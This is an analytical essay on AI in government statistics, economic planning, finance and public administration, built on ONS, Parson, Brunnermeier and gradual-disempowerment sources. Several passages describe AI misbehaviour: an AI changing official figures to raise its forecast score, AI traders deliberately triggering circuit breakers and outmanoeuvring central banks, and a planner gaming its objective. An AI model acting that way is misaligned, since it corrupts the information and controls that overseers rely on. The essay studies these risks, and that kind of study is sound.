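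Britain has the best-documented plan to use the codes without human review. *Survey Assist*, a public record from the Office for National Statistics (ONS), describes a tool in development that uses a language model to ask people follow-up questions about their work and then assign a code. ONS writes that the tool's decisions "will stand". Clerks check the codes during testing, but ONS expects far too many answers for them to continue afterwards, and nobody can go back to respondents later to find out whether a code was right. Google owns the model and updates it from time to time.

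ONS has reasonable answers to some of these concerns. Its new online survey already codes answers automatically, but the coding often fails because people write too little, so the follow-up questions should help. Analysts will still judge whether the totals are plausible. ONS is also building a module that will regularly test the tool against a set of correctly coded answers. These tests should catch a bad update from Google, but because the set is fixed, they cannot reveal mistakes about jobs that did not exist when people coded it.

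Other statistics offices are also adopting AI, some faster than others. Statistics Austria (2026) uses it to classify clothing for the consumer price index and to correct codes for business balance sheets, while Statistics Netherlands' *Large language models at CBS* (2025) recommended giving all staff a chat and coding assistant and continuing to research more specialised uses. *SOCbot* (2026) describes a British research project that, like Survey Assist, puts the language model inside the questionnaire. Some agencies share their tools. The Australian Bureau of Statistics intends to use its occupation coding service for the 2026 census and also offers it to other agencies, according to APSC's *Whole of Australian Government Occupation Coding Service*. Munongerwa (2025), in *Automating Occupation Coding in Zimbabwe*, reports that Zimbabwe's statistics agency built its system with help from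 ONS. Sharing makes figures easier to compare, but two agencies that use the same tool will also make the same mistakes, so their agreement is little evidence that the figures are right.

### Surveys without people

Researchers and market research firms have gone further and replaced survey respondents with language models. In this method, called silicon sampling, the model receives a description of a person, such as age, sex, region and party, and answers as that person might. The best results match real answers closely. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) cites correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 with real answers in an early American study. In 57 surveys about personal-care products, according to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), simulated customers ranked the products about 90% as reliably as real people who take the same survey twice.

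The method does worse on questions of more interest to a government. *Answering the persona, not the person* reports that in the European Social Survey, the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03, and rose to only 0.52 when the model was told which country each person lived in. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku (2026) gave models Taiwanese respondents' answers to some questions and had them predict the answers to others. The models were right 52% of the time overall, 67% on party politics and 23% on sovereignty, which is perhaps the question a Taiwanese government most needs to get right. A conventional statistical model trained on real answers from the same population did at most 6 points better overall, so part of the problem is that people are hard to predict. Ku used fairly small open models, and stronger ones may well do better.

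Simulated surveys are also less accurate for some groups than for others. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that an earlier study in Singapore found simulations more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian people, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites evidence that a model's answers change with the order and labelling of the options. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) discusses how a simulation can get each question right and still misrepresent which opinions the same people hold together. A party that relied on such a survey could know how many voters want lower taxes and how many want more hospitals, without knowing how many want both.

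A better model would fix some of these errors, but it would still infer today's opinions from older evidence. If people changed their minds last month because of something the government did, a simulated survey might miss a shift that a real one could detect.

### Why one system cannot check itself

Suppose 7% of the workforce is unemployed, but an AI system reports 5% because it counts people with a few hours of casual work as fully employed. Using its own figures, it forecasts 5% for next year. A year later the true rate is still 7%, the system reports 5% again, and its evaluation finds no error in the forecast. Any bias that shifts the forecast and the published figure by the same amount cancels out when the two are compared. The comparison can still expose random mistakes and sudden jumps, but it can't expose this shared error, which is the one a minister needs to find.

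This requires no dishonesty. If the system's developers rewarded it for accurate forecasts, though, it could also improve its score by changing the figures. Christiano expected this kind of failure from powerful optimisers aimed at what people can measure. In either case, the minister who trusted the wrong adviser and got 0.365 instead of 0.905 could still see 0.905 in the official results. If parliament and the newspapers use the same figures, they will see 0.905 too, and the minister will be back in the position of Weber's absolute monarch.

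Checking the AI therefore requires at least one source of information whose errors have different causes from the AI's. That source can be less accurate than the AI. If a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen members of the workforce found 7% unemployment, its margin of error would be about 1.6 points. That is crude, but enough to cast doubt on an AI's figure of 5%. To catch an error of half a point, the survey would need about 10,000 people.

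### Rival advisers and independent surveys

Rulers have dealt with this problem before. Weber describes how princes gathered councils of specialists, partly to use their knowledge and partly to keep "one expert in check by others". Governments today could buy forecasts from competing AI companies, keep running surveys of real people, and listen to businesses. Weber thought that businesses often knew their own field better than officials did, because a firm loses money when it miscalculates, whereas an official suffers no direct economic loss from errors in the official statistics. This is a good reply, and it makes a large difference in the model, where learning that α is 0.3 raises the minister's payoff from 0.365 to 0.545.

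The weakness of a second opinion is that the minister who most needs it sees the least reason to pay for it. A minister who is certain that α = 0.9 expects to learn nothing from an audit and will be tempted to cut it when the budget is tight. The need for speed also makes a second opinion harder to keep. Weber's councils disappeared when rulers came to need quick, unambiguous decisions more than thorough preparation.

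Consulting rival AI advisers helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each adviser's forecast is typically off by 1 point. Averaging four forecasts with independent errors cuts the typical error to 0.5 points. But if the errors have a correlation of 0.9, because the companies trained their systems on much the same data, the average is still off by √(0.9 + 0.1/4), or about 0.96 points, which is barely better than a single forecast. When the advisers do disagree, the minister has to decide which one to believe, which is difficult for someone who knows much less about the subject than they do.

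Independent surveys can also fail simply because people stop answering. In 2023 so few people responded to Britain's Labour Force Survey that ONS temporarily stopped producing estimates from it, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026). In *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey*, McKeown and Lambert (2026) expect the switch to its online replacement in 2027. Real households will still say whether they have work, so the survey can remain an independent check on an AI's unemployment figure. But ONS is building Survey Assist for the replacement, so the survey would be a much weaker check on which industries are growing, because an AI would have sorted the answers.

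ONS could restore that part of the check by having clerks code a fresh random sample of answers every year. Zambian officials in the capital take about a minute to classify each answer, and at that rate 2,000 answers would take roughly 33 hours. That is very little work, as long as the office still employs people who know how to do it.

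## Whether an AI could plan an economy, and who would choose its goals

A government needs more than accurate figures to decide what its economy should produce. Under central planning, one authority allocates resources instead of leaving this to the market, so it has to weigh every use of steel, land and labour against every other. Economists have argued for about a century over whether any authority can do that. AI has reopened the argument, and it also raises the question of who would choose the planner's goal, since even a perfect planner would need to be given one.

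### The calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a socialist state could not plan rationally, however capable its officials were. As Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) summarise his argument in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, machines, factories and raw materials have no genuine market prices unless private owners trade them, and without those prices a planner cannot allocate them efficiently. Suppose a planner can build a bridge with either 500 tonnes of steel and 20,000 hours of labour or 3,000 tonnes of concrete and 25,000 hours of labour. The planner needs a common unit to compare these options, and prices provide one. If steel costs 1,000 dollars a tonne, concrete 100 dollars a tonne and labour 20 dollars an hour, the steel bridge costs 900,000 dollars and the concrete one 800,000. The comparison is useful because the price of steel reflects what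 other buyers would have paid for it.

Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied in 1936 that a planning board could find the right prices by trial and error. The board starts with arbitrary prices, raises a price when demand exceeds supply, and lowers it when supply exceeds demand. Suppose that at a price of p dollars, builders want 100 − 2p truckloads of timber and sawmills offer 3p. The board doesn't know these formulas and sees only the shortage. At 10 dollars the shortage is 80 − 30 = 50 truckloads. If the board raises the price by a tenth of the shortage, to 15 dollars, the shortage falls to 25, and further steps bring the price closer to 20 dollars, where supply and demand are equal. But if the board raised the price by half the shortage, to 35 dollars, it would find a surplus of 75 truckloads and, by the same rule, cut the price below zero. Lange later acknowledged that he had simply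 assumed the process would settle down.

The most influential objection came from another Austrian economist, Hayek (1945), who argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the knowledge a planner needs never exists in one place. Much of it concerns particular circumstances, such as which lorry is about to travel half empty, and the people on the spot know it best. A planner's statistics lump together goods that differ in location and quality, although a decision may depend on those differences. Prices make it unnecessary to collect all this knowledge. When a copper mine floods, copper becomes more expensive, and its users use less of it without having to know about the flood.

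Lange's famous answer in *The Computer and the Market* (1967) was "so what's the trouble?" He argued that a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, and that the market was merely an old-fashioned computing device. He was more cautious in the rest of the essay, conceding that some economic processes may be too complex for any computer and that the actual market would have to confirm a computer's forecasts. He also wrote that long-term planning begins by setting an objective function, such as the largest possible increase in national income over some period. His answer addressed the complaint that there were too many equations to solve, but not Hayek's complaint that nobody could write them down.

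The Soviet Union and Chile both had plans to use computers to help run their economies. In 1962 the Soviet computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed OGAS, a nationwide computer network to help allocate resources. Cosmos Institute's *AI won’t fix central planning*, an essay opposed to such schemes, says the proposal alarmed Washington so much that the CIA set up a task force. But Soviet leaders never built the network because of its price, the equivalent of more than a trillion dollars today. In Chile, the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer led the design of Cybersyn, which used telex machines to help Salvador Allende's socialist government manage the economy. Martinelli's *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning* adds that the project began sampling the public's needs anonymously so that the system could adjust its production plans. The military coup of 1973 ended Cybersyn.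 Because price stopped one project and force stopped the other, neither shows whether a computer can plan an economy.

### Planning by quantities, by prices or by taxes

Later writers could continue the argument only by guessing how powerful computers would become. Parson (2020), in *Max*, avoids this by assuming an AI planner, Max, with unlimited computing power and all the good algorithms it needs. The remaining questions are whether Max could get the data, whether people would cooperate, and what it should aim for. In this thought experiment, people still choose what to buy, goods are scarce, and many people work, mostly in firms. Parson also assumes that humans remain in control of the AI, so we can't learn from the exercise whether they would.

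The AI could tell every firm which inputs it will receive and what it must produce, as Soviet planners did. With perfect computation, the planned inputs and outputs would all match. Parson still rejects this design because managers could meet their targets in harmful ways. A manager who only has to deliver 10,000 pairs of boots can use thinner leather, steal some of the supplies, mistreat the staff or pour dye into the river, as long as the AI doesn't find out. The AI could also prescribe the leather, the shifts and the waste disposal, but then there would be little point in having a human manager. Parson thinks replacing the managers with other AI systems would change the problem but not remove it, since those systems might have aims of their own. This argument about AI managers is the weakest part of the case against planning by quantities, because it depends on how well people can align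 them. Parson also objects that the design could amount to compulsory labour, however well the AI managers are aligned.

Alternatively, the AI could set every price and let firms decide what to buy and make. A manager could then earn more by finding cheaper inputs or making better products, provided the firm keeps enough of the profit. (Lange's scheme would have taxed away the entire surplus.) But to get the prices right, the AI would have to know everything buyers and sellers know about their own costs, stocks and tastes, and most of its prices would then be very close to those a market would produce.

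Parson therefore prefers to let buyers and sellers agree on a price and have the AI add a tax or a subsidy. Economists call this a Pigovian tax, and it equals the harm that a sale does to people other than the buyer and seller. The AI would make fossil fuels more expensive and health care cheaper, and take away the extra profits that firms earn from a lack of competition. It would need less private information, because trade reveals much of it, but more scientific knowledge, such as how a chemical spreads through a river. Parson expects an AI to do much better than present methods on the science. For shoppers, this would resemble a sales tax that differs from product to product. Parson acknowledges that this AI looks more like a comprehensive regulator than a replacement for the market.

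### One price and several right answers

Suppose a bag of fertiliser sells for 40 dollars. Some of it seeps into the groundwater, where it does 10 dollars of damage this year and, because the water moves slowly, another 200 dollars of damage in 50 years. Suppose also that the AI knows all this with certainty. To set the tax, it still has to decide how much the later damage counts today. The usual method is to choose a discount rate r, the yearly rate at which future gains and losses count for less:

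tax = 10 + 200/(1 + r)^50

| Discount rate | What the later damage counts for today | Tax | Final price of a bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 | $210 | $250 |
| 1% | $122 | $132 | $172 |
| 3% | $46 | $56 | $96 |
| 5% | $17 | $27 | $67 |

A farmer who expects a bag to add 80 dollars to the harvest will buy it if the rate is 5% but not if it is 3%. The chemistry and the forecast are the same in every row.

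Part of the discount rate is factual. Economists often calculate it as r = δ + ηg, where g is the growth rate of incomes, which an AI might forecast very well. The term η measures aversion to inequality, or how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. The term δ measures how much less people count merely because they live later, and an AI can't work out what δ ought to be from economic data, however much it has. With g = 2%, δ = 1% and η = 1, the discount rate is 3%.

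A parliament might double η from 1 to 2 to help poor people today without expecting this to cut the fertiliser tax. The discount rate would rise to 5%, and the tax would fall from 56 to 27 dollars. On this forecast future people will be richer, so a stronger preference for helping the poor gives less weight to helping future people.

Parson mentions that a political process could avoid discounting by setting a limit on pollution. The AI would then find the prices that keep the economy within that limit at the lowest cost. Many people would find a limit easier to debate than a discount rate, but choosing the limit involves the same judgement about how much to protect people 50 years from now.

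### Four numbers for a parliament

An AI that only corrected pollution and monopoly profits might not need a complete definition of a good society. One that also redistributed income would. Parson suggests that its objective function could add up everyone's welfare, with four numbers to settle how:

- how much extra weight the worse-off receive
- how much weight later years receive
- how cautious to be when outcomes are uncertain
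- how much material consumption counts compared with other things, such as a clean environment

Each person's AI assistant would learn what that person, on reflection, considers good for them, which may differ from what they buy. The assistant would pass on only the part that matters for the economy.

Parson insists that people must choose the objective function by a democratic process. Parliament could write the four numbers into law and revise them from time to time, parties could campaign on them, or a jury of randomly selected citizens could set them. This would give voters an unusually direct say over the whole economy. Voters who care about inequality could vote for a higher number instead of having to guess, as they do now, how hundreds of policies will affect it.

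This simplicity means that voters can't ask for anything the four numbers don't cover. No setting would keep village pharmacies open, for example, without also changing many other prices. Parson leaves the state its other powers, so parliament could still subsidise the pharmacies by law. As with the AI-planned health budget, this would require officials who could still work out the cost of the alternative themselves. Parson admits in a note that the scheme sharply narrows democratic control of the economy.

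Parson considers capture the biggest risk, in which someone distorts the objective function, or the steps between it and the final prices, to serve their own interests. In an economy with sales of 30 trillion dollars a year, shifting prices by just a hundredth of one percent moves 3 billion dollars. Four public numbers leave little room for such distortion, but there are many technical steps between those numbers and the price of a bag of fertiliser, and few people could check them. The AI's apparent neutrality would also help to hide any interference. Parson recommends transparency, vigilance and a right of appeal, but concedes that little more than exhortation is possible at this level of generality.

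Letting the AI set a separate tax for each buyer and seller creates another danger. It could then charge poor people less, or penalise firms whose managers make their workers miserable. Parson points out that nothing in the method limits it to such uses. It could also tax people for being grumpy or for belonging to an unpopular religion. It could control their lives through what they earn and pay, without giving orders.

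### How targets get gamed

According to Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in the 1970s, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Brunnermeier (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, applies this to an AI trader that must keep its "value at risk" low. This common measure gives the loss that a bank will not exceed with, say, 99% probability, but it doesn't reflect how large the losses in the remaining 1% of cases could be. Suppose the AI sells insurance that brings in $1 million a year and has a 0.9% chance of costing $200 million. On average the bank loses $0.8 million a year, since 0.9% of $200 million is $1.8 million. But the measure shows no risk, because the chance of the $200 million loss is below 1%.

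An economy-wide planner would have this problem with its own goal. If the goal were to maximize people's total satisfaction, as reported by their assistants, the AI could raise the total by improving people's lives or by making them easier to satisfy.

People would also try to game the planner. If the AI paid 30 dollars for every bicycle repair, because repairs save materials, a shop and its customers could split the money for unneeded repairs. Parson's corrective taxes rely on honest market prices as a starting point, and Parson assumes in a note that Goodhart's law does not fundamentally spoil them. In the main text, Parson is less confident and suggests that the AI might sometimes have to calculate prices itself as a check. A more intelligent planner would catch more of the unneeded repairs, but it would also be better at finding loopholes in its own objective function, which would make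 that kind of gaming harder to stop.

One proposed remedy is to leave the AI unsure of its goal. Brunnermeier suggests, following earlier work by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, that an AI used in finance should treat its instructions as evidence about what regulators want, and keep learning from how they behave. An AI that regards its goal as incomplete has a reason to accept correction, but that reason weakens as the AI grows more certain, even if it is wrong. The AI may also be learning from officials who already follow its advice, in which case their behaviour reveals little about what they would otherwise have wanted.

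### Whether AI has answered Hayek

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think that AI weakens Hayek's case in two ways. It turns local knowledge into data that can travel, and it lets a central office process far more of that data. They model a headquarters with N branches, of which it can handle K. Central control makes a manager's effort λ times as productive by coordinating the branches, and α is the share of the effort's value that a manager could achieve alone. With similar branches, central ownership is certain to be better if

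λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For ten branches and α = 0.3, coordination must make effort about 2.7 times as productive if headquarters can handle only five of them. If AI lets it handle all ten, 1.4 times is enough. In the same framework, local ownership is better when the managers' knowledge cannot be transferred at all, which is Hayek's conclusion.

Their evidence comes mostly from shops. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system at headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. Walmart's head office took over decisions about what each store would stock from store managers. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. This is good evidence that computers can replace local managers' judgement, but much weaker evidence about planning a national economy, because Walmart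 has market prices to guide it when it buys from suppliers and sells to customers who can go elsewhere.

Martinelli denies that any AI could replace the market. He describes a template for a planning algorithm from Gmeiner and Harper (2022), in which one part proposes ways to allocate resources, another predicts their results, and another ranks them against the planners' goals. All the goals come from outside the algorithm. Martinelli argues that a market depends on entrepreneurs, who invent new goals, and that only individual humans can do this. According to a footnote, however, his conclusion assumes that artificial general intelligence is impossible in principle, which anyone who takes superintelligence seriously has no reason to accept. Martinelli also sets planners a very high standard, requiring that each person in a town of 1,000 receive exactly the car they would have chosen in a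 free market. A government might well adopt a planner that fell short of this, especially if the government cared more about pollution or equality than about matching every preference.

A better argument, from Cosmos Institute, is that some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody takes a risk. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979 anyway. People wanted it partly because it existed, so more data about what they wanted in 1978 would not have helped. But an AI planner could also experiment. Parson describes one that encourages firms to try new products by offering slightly better prices, then watches what sells. It might be less adventurous than thousands of rival firms, because a single planner's blind spots would affect every experiment.

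Training an AI on old market data would not supply all the missing knowledge either. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a preprint on foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data), argues that market data lacks opportunity costs, meaning what each resource would have been worth in its next best use. Competitive bidding reveals these costs. If a builder rents a crane for 900 dollars a day, the rental record doesn't show that a shipyard would have paid 880. The preprint's dataset covers 127 AI companies and what helped them survive, so it does not test whether an AI could plan an economy.

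These arguments are strong against an AI that abolishes markets but weak against Parson's preferred design, in which builders and shipyards still bid for cranes and an entrepreneur can still launch a product like the Walkman.

### Whether the knowledge problem keeps people in charge

Hayek argued that an economy works badly when decisions are made far from the relevant knowledge. This doesn't guarantee that humans will stay in control of their economies, because governments have adopted arrangements that work badly, as the Soviet Union did when it kept central planning for decades. A government that replaced its markets with an AI might get poor results and still be unable to go back, because the firms and prices it needed would be gone. Cosmos Institute calls dismantling the price system an irreversible wager for this reason.

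Hayek's argument for leaving decisions to whoever is on the spot also applies to AI systems. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig consider an economy in which AI systems make all the decisions, some of them still locally, for instance because signals take time to travel. Each shop, farm and lorry could have its own AI agent, and these agents could trade at market prices. Such an economy would satisfy Hayek's argument about knowledge, but people might have no more influence over it than over a single planner.

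The knowledge problem protects people wherever they know something that AI systems can't learn. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention unusual tastes, rare cases with little data, and skills such as reading a face, but they expect these advantages to shrink. Only people's authority over what they want would then remain. Keeping that authority depends on rights and institutions, and Hayek's argument about efficiency doesn't guarantee it.

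### Central banks and AI traders

Central banks already plan one price, the short-term interest rate, and they do it through markets. A bank announces how it will set the rate, traders adjust long-term rates in response, and those rates affect how much households and firms borrow. Brunnermeier's paper, written for the Kansas City Fed's Jackson Hole conference in August 2026, examines what could happen if AI systems do most of the trading. The scenario is deliberately pessimistic and speculative, and Brunnermeier thinks the benefits of AI in finance will probably outweigh the dangers.

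The danger is "asymmetric understanding", in which AI traders can predict the central bank but the bank can't predict them. The AI systems train on the bank's speeches and minutes, while nobody at the bank can follow how those systems reach their decisions. Brunnermeier compares this to a move by the program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which commentators took for a mistake and only later understood was strong. Similarly, traders could arrange their debts so that any rise in interest rates would cause a financial crisis, and the bank would discover too late that it had to rescue them.

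AI traders would also make market prices harder to interpret. A human economist can often guess why a bond has become cheaper, but not if the reason lies inside thousands of opaque models. Parson's corrective taxes start from market prices, so even if an AI planner could still interpret those prices, the people supervising it would find it harder to tell whether its taxes made sense.

Brunnermeier considers regulators' two emergency tools partly an illusion in this scenario. The first is a circuit breaker, which halts trading after a sharp fall in prices and gives people time to work out what is happening. Circuit breakers have helped to contain sudden crashes, but AI traders could learn to trigger a halt on purpose to freeze out their rivals, or position themselves to profit when trading resumes. The second is a kill switch, which would shut down AI trading altogether. Regulators would have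 the legal power to use it but a very good reason not to, because algorithms supply most of the market's liquidity, meaning that they are usually the ones ready to buy when others want to sell. Switching them off would leave many investors with half-finished hedges against losses and set off demands for cash that they could not meet, and human traders could not fill the gap.

In other proposals, Brunnermeier accepts that the bank can't outsmart AI traders. It should follow simple, strict rules, because every refinement gives the traders something more to exploit. If it wants to be unpredictable, it should choose at random within announced limits, since an AI could detect the pattern in deliberate vagueness. Brunnermeier also says regulators should ideally have a more capable AI model than the firms they supervise. That might restore the balance between the bank and the traders, but officials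 would then depend on an AI whose reasoning they couldn't follow either.

The most practical proposal is to keep a separate, slower market for human traders. If the AI market failed, essential trading could move there, and regulators could use the kill switch without stopping all trade. The human market would work in an emergency only if people already used it regularly and kept their skills. Splitting the market makes trading less efficient, so somebody would have to pay for it even in years when nothing went wrong.

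## Why handing over decisions may be hard to refuse

A separate market for human traders would cost money every year, as would almost any arrangement that keeps people involved in decisions. The first premise is that whoever pays that cost loses out to competitors who don't. Suppose two haulage firms bid for loads that customers post online, and each load goes to the first acceptable bid. One firm lets an AI agent bid within a second. At the other, a manager spends five minutes approving each bid, so that firm gets only the loads nobody else wanted. The manager can catch up by setting a minimum price in advance and letting an AI make any bid above it. The manager then keeps some control but no longer decides on individual loads.

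Customers may then notice that bids arrive instantly and start splitting their orders into smaller loads whose prices change by the minute. A fixed minimum price would soon be out of date, so the manager would need an AI to set that too. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes this as self-reinforcing dependence, in which everyone needs more AI to keep up once AI-run operations set the pace. In this account, AI starts with emails and administrative tasks and ends up running departments and supply chains too large for any person to manage, although nobody intended to give up authority. Governments would come to rely on automated defence in the same way, because an army without it would be outmatched.

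They support this with reasoning but offer little data. Still, their own recommendations illustrate how hard it is to stay out of such a race. They advise states to adopt AI-enabled weapons and carefully integrate AI into military command, because national strength increasingly depends on AI, while also asking states to maintain meaningful human control.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) adds that employers have to pay minimum wages and social contributions for people but not for AI. It also expects people to stop training for work that AI seems likely to take over, which would leave fewer people to choose from later. It lists three incentives for states to use AI. The first is rivalry with other states. The second is efficiency, since AI can work around the clock and apply a new regulation almost instantly. The third is obedience, since AI systems, unlike human officials,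 don't take bribes, build up their own power bases or refuse orders on grounds of conscience, provided that somebody actually controls them.

Of the reasons to hand over decisions, only rivalry creates a race. A government with no rivals would still want cheap, obedient AI staff, so a treaty between states would not remove that temptation. Rivalry also affects some parts of government much more than others. A slow army can lose a war, but a slow permit office doesn't go bankrupt or lose its applicants to another ministry.

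### A payoff table for two governments

Suppose two rival governments each choose whether to keep human approval of important decisions or hand those decisions over to AI. If both keep human approval, each gets a payoff of 4 (the numbers here are invented). A government that hands over decisions loses 2, because it can no longer correct the AI's mistakes or easily change course. If only one government hands over decisions, it gains 3 from its greater speed and the other loses 3.

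| | B keeps human approval | B hands over |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human approval | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| A hands over | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps human approval, A gets 5 by handing over decisions and 4 by keeping it too. If B hands over decisions, A gets 2 by doing the same and 1 by refusing. A therefore does better by handing over decisions, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both end up with 2, although each would get 4 if both kept human approval. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

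If a is the advantage from speed and c is the harm from losing control, each government gains a − c by handing over decisions, whatever the other does, but if both hand over, each is worse off by c. The dilemma exists only when c is above zero but smaller than a. If c were larger than a, each government would refuse even if the other didn't. If c were negative, because the AI governed better than people and still accepted correction, both would be right to hand over.

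Governments also have to know what c is. Two governments that wrongly believed it was zero would hand over decisions without noticing a dilemma or seeing a reason to negotiate. The table also represents each government as a single person, but the minister who gains from a faster system and the citizens who lose control may be different people. A minister may therefore hand over decisions even when c is larger than a for the country.

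### Repetition, detection and the number of players

Governments face this choice again and again, which makes restraint easier. Suppose each keeps human approval until the other hands over, and then hands over for good. A government that breaks the arrangement gets 5 this year and 2 in every later year, instead of 4 every year. If d is how much next year counts relative to this year, restraint is at least as good when

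4/(1 − d) ≥ 5 + 2d/(1 − d)

which simplifies to d ≥ 1/3. Next year has to count only a third as much as this year, which is not very demanding.

That assumes the rival notices a breach within a year. If it takes k years to notice, the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ 1/3, so with a five-year delay d must be at least 0.80. A leader who cares only about payoffs while in office, and has an even chance each year of still being there the next, has a d of 0.5. This leader will keep an agreement if the rival would notice a breach within one year, but not if it would take two, because 0.5² is 0.25, which is less than 1/3.

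Verification helps by shortening the delay, but it would be hard to verify how a government makes its decisions. Inspectors can count data centres, but they would have much more trouble finding out whether the officials in a ministry still judge the cases they sign. Hendrycks and colleagues think a treaty to halt AI development would be ineffective without verification, because each side would fear the other's secret work. A treaty on using AI in government could fail for the same reason.

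Repetition doesn't help if the first government to hand over gains a permanent lead. That government gets 5 every year instead of 4, so the more a government cares about the future, the more it wants to move first. Hendrycks and colleagues think the lead from a rapid cycle of AI systems improving AI could last for years or indefinitely. A lasting lead seems unlikely for ordinary office software, since a rival can buy a similar system a year later.

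An agreement is also more likely to break when it has more parties. If each party has a 5% chance of breaking it in a given year, independently of the others, an agreement between two parties has about a 90% chance of surviving the year. With 20 parties, the chance is about 36%.

### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system, Diella, to parliament as minister for public procurement, meaning the state's purchases from private firms. Diella had started as a virtual assistant on the government's online services platform, according to MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?* Fortune (2025) reported that opposition members banged on their tables and boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament.

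The main documented motive is fighting corruption. *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) cites 30 former high officials prosecuted and 10 officials convicted in corruption cases. Rama also promised faster government and wanted to show off Albania's technology before the country joins the European Union, which it hopes to do by 2030. Verfassungsblog (2026) adds that weak administrative capacity has held back Albania's accession and that AI tools might relieve some of the bottlenecks. Rama praised Diella for never sleeping, needing no pay and having no personal interests, qualities close to the efficiency and obedience that Kulveit and colleagues list.

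Diella is meant to do an administrator's job, judging the bids for each contract and choosing the winner. According to Firstpost, Rama said that responsibility for awarding tenders would move step by step from the ministries to the AI, but the government had not disclosed how much human oversight there would be. Tirfax News reported a promise that AI would power 95% of the procurement process by 2026 and remove human contact from nearly every stage.

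There is much less evidence that this has happened. DW described official decisions by Diella as something that could technically happen one day. *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated notice from the government's Media and Information Agency, lists using AI in procurement as an aim for the autumn of the following year. Rama has since announced a second system, Gjoni, to handle a range of procurement processes. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, he said that, contrary to the original idea, anyone with concerns would be able to follow the process and check it by hand. Artan Fuga, a communications professor quoted by DW, thinks Diella was mainly a distraction that left the opposition debating an avatar instead of the government's programme.

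Albania is weak evidence that rivals force governments to hand over decisions, because no competing state stood to gain by awarding road contracts faster. Albania's hope of joining the EU creates pressure both for and against handing over decisions. It gives the government a reason to modernise visibly, but the EU's AI Act treats public-sector decision tools as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. MIR Online notes that Albania is not yet bound by the act. In the payoff table, if an outside body imposed a penalty of more than 1 for handing over decisions, human approval would be the better choice for each government. Losing bidders also add some pressure, since they have money at stake and Rama expects them to want to check every page.

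Three other systems show different motives. The US General Services Administration plans to automate a million work hours a year, about the work of 500 full-time employees. The people left before the work was automated, and their absence is a reason to automate it whether or not AI does it better. The motive for Survey Assist, Britain's occupation-coding tool, is the large number of answers to code. Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, is the clearest case of rivalry creating a need for speed.

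| System | Job | How far the handover goes | Motive | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diella, Albania | Administrator | At first, AI was to award contracts; now people are to be able to check the process | Corruption, speed, EU membership | Mostly announced |
| General Services Administration, US | Administrator | Unclear | Probably a shortage of staff | Planned |
| Survey Assist, UK | Statistician | AI assigns the codes; analysts judge the totals | Too many answers for clerks | In development |
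| Maven, US | Planner | AI suggests strike options; operators decide | Speed in war, judging by its use | Working |

Of the four cases, only Maven is in full use, and it is the only one that involves an enemy. This fits the competition argument, but four cases prove little, and Maven is also one of the two in which AI has the least formal authority. AI text in a British act of parliament is an even weaker handover, since parliament voted on the act. Formal authority does not show whether the people who decide in such cases really review anything.

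### Slow offices and few leaders

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform society, even if its abilities improve much faster. They compare AI to electricity. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and reorganised the work, which took decades. Organisations that adopt AI also have to change their procedures, and they move especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control, partly because a firm loses money on a system it can't rely on.

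This claim is about adoption, so rapid progress in AI since 2025 doesn't refute it. The gap between Rama's promises and Albania's results supports the claim, but Maven doesn't, since it multiplied the number of targets fifty-fold in an area where mistakes kill people. The reason for a delay also matters. A delay caused by a ministry's old computers ends when the ministry replaces them. But if adoption is slow because the law requires an official to make the decision and answer for it, the government has refused part of the handover and can keep refusing.

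In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that a race is avoidable even if AI spreads quickly. Davidson thinks dozens of people control the few states and companies that lead in AI. These people deal with each other repeatedly, so they could reach a stable agreement, and governments can regulate the companies. If developers had solved alignment, these leaders could also ask a truthful AI whether they were about to lose power. Davidson finds it hard to see why the presidents of the United States and China would then compete so fiercely that both lost control. Davidson guesses that everyone being disempowered despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

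The view that having a small number of players helps has some formal support. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the 80,000 Hours podcast about an exchange at a conference. One speaker discussed how competition between states limits what they can spend on their citizens' welfare. Another researcher replied with a model in which two powers reach a stable equilibrium and still spend a lot on welfare.

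Davidson's argument applies better to building AI than to using it. Few states can build a leading system, but almost any ministry can buy one. Albania, for example, appointed an AI minister without being a leader in AI. An agreement among the leading states would affect these ministries only if it also restricted what AI companies could sell. Even a successful agreement among a few dozen leaders would not necessarily keep anyone but those leaders in charge.

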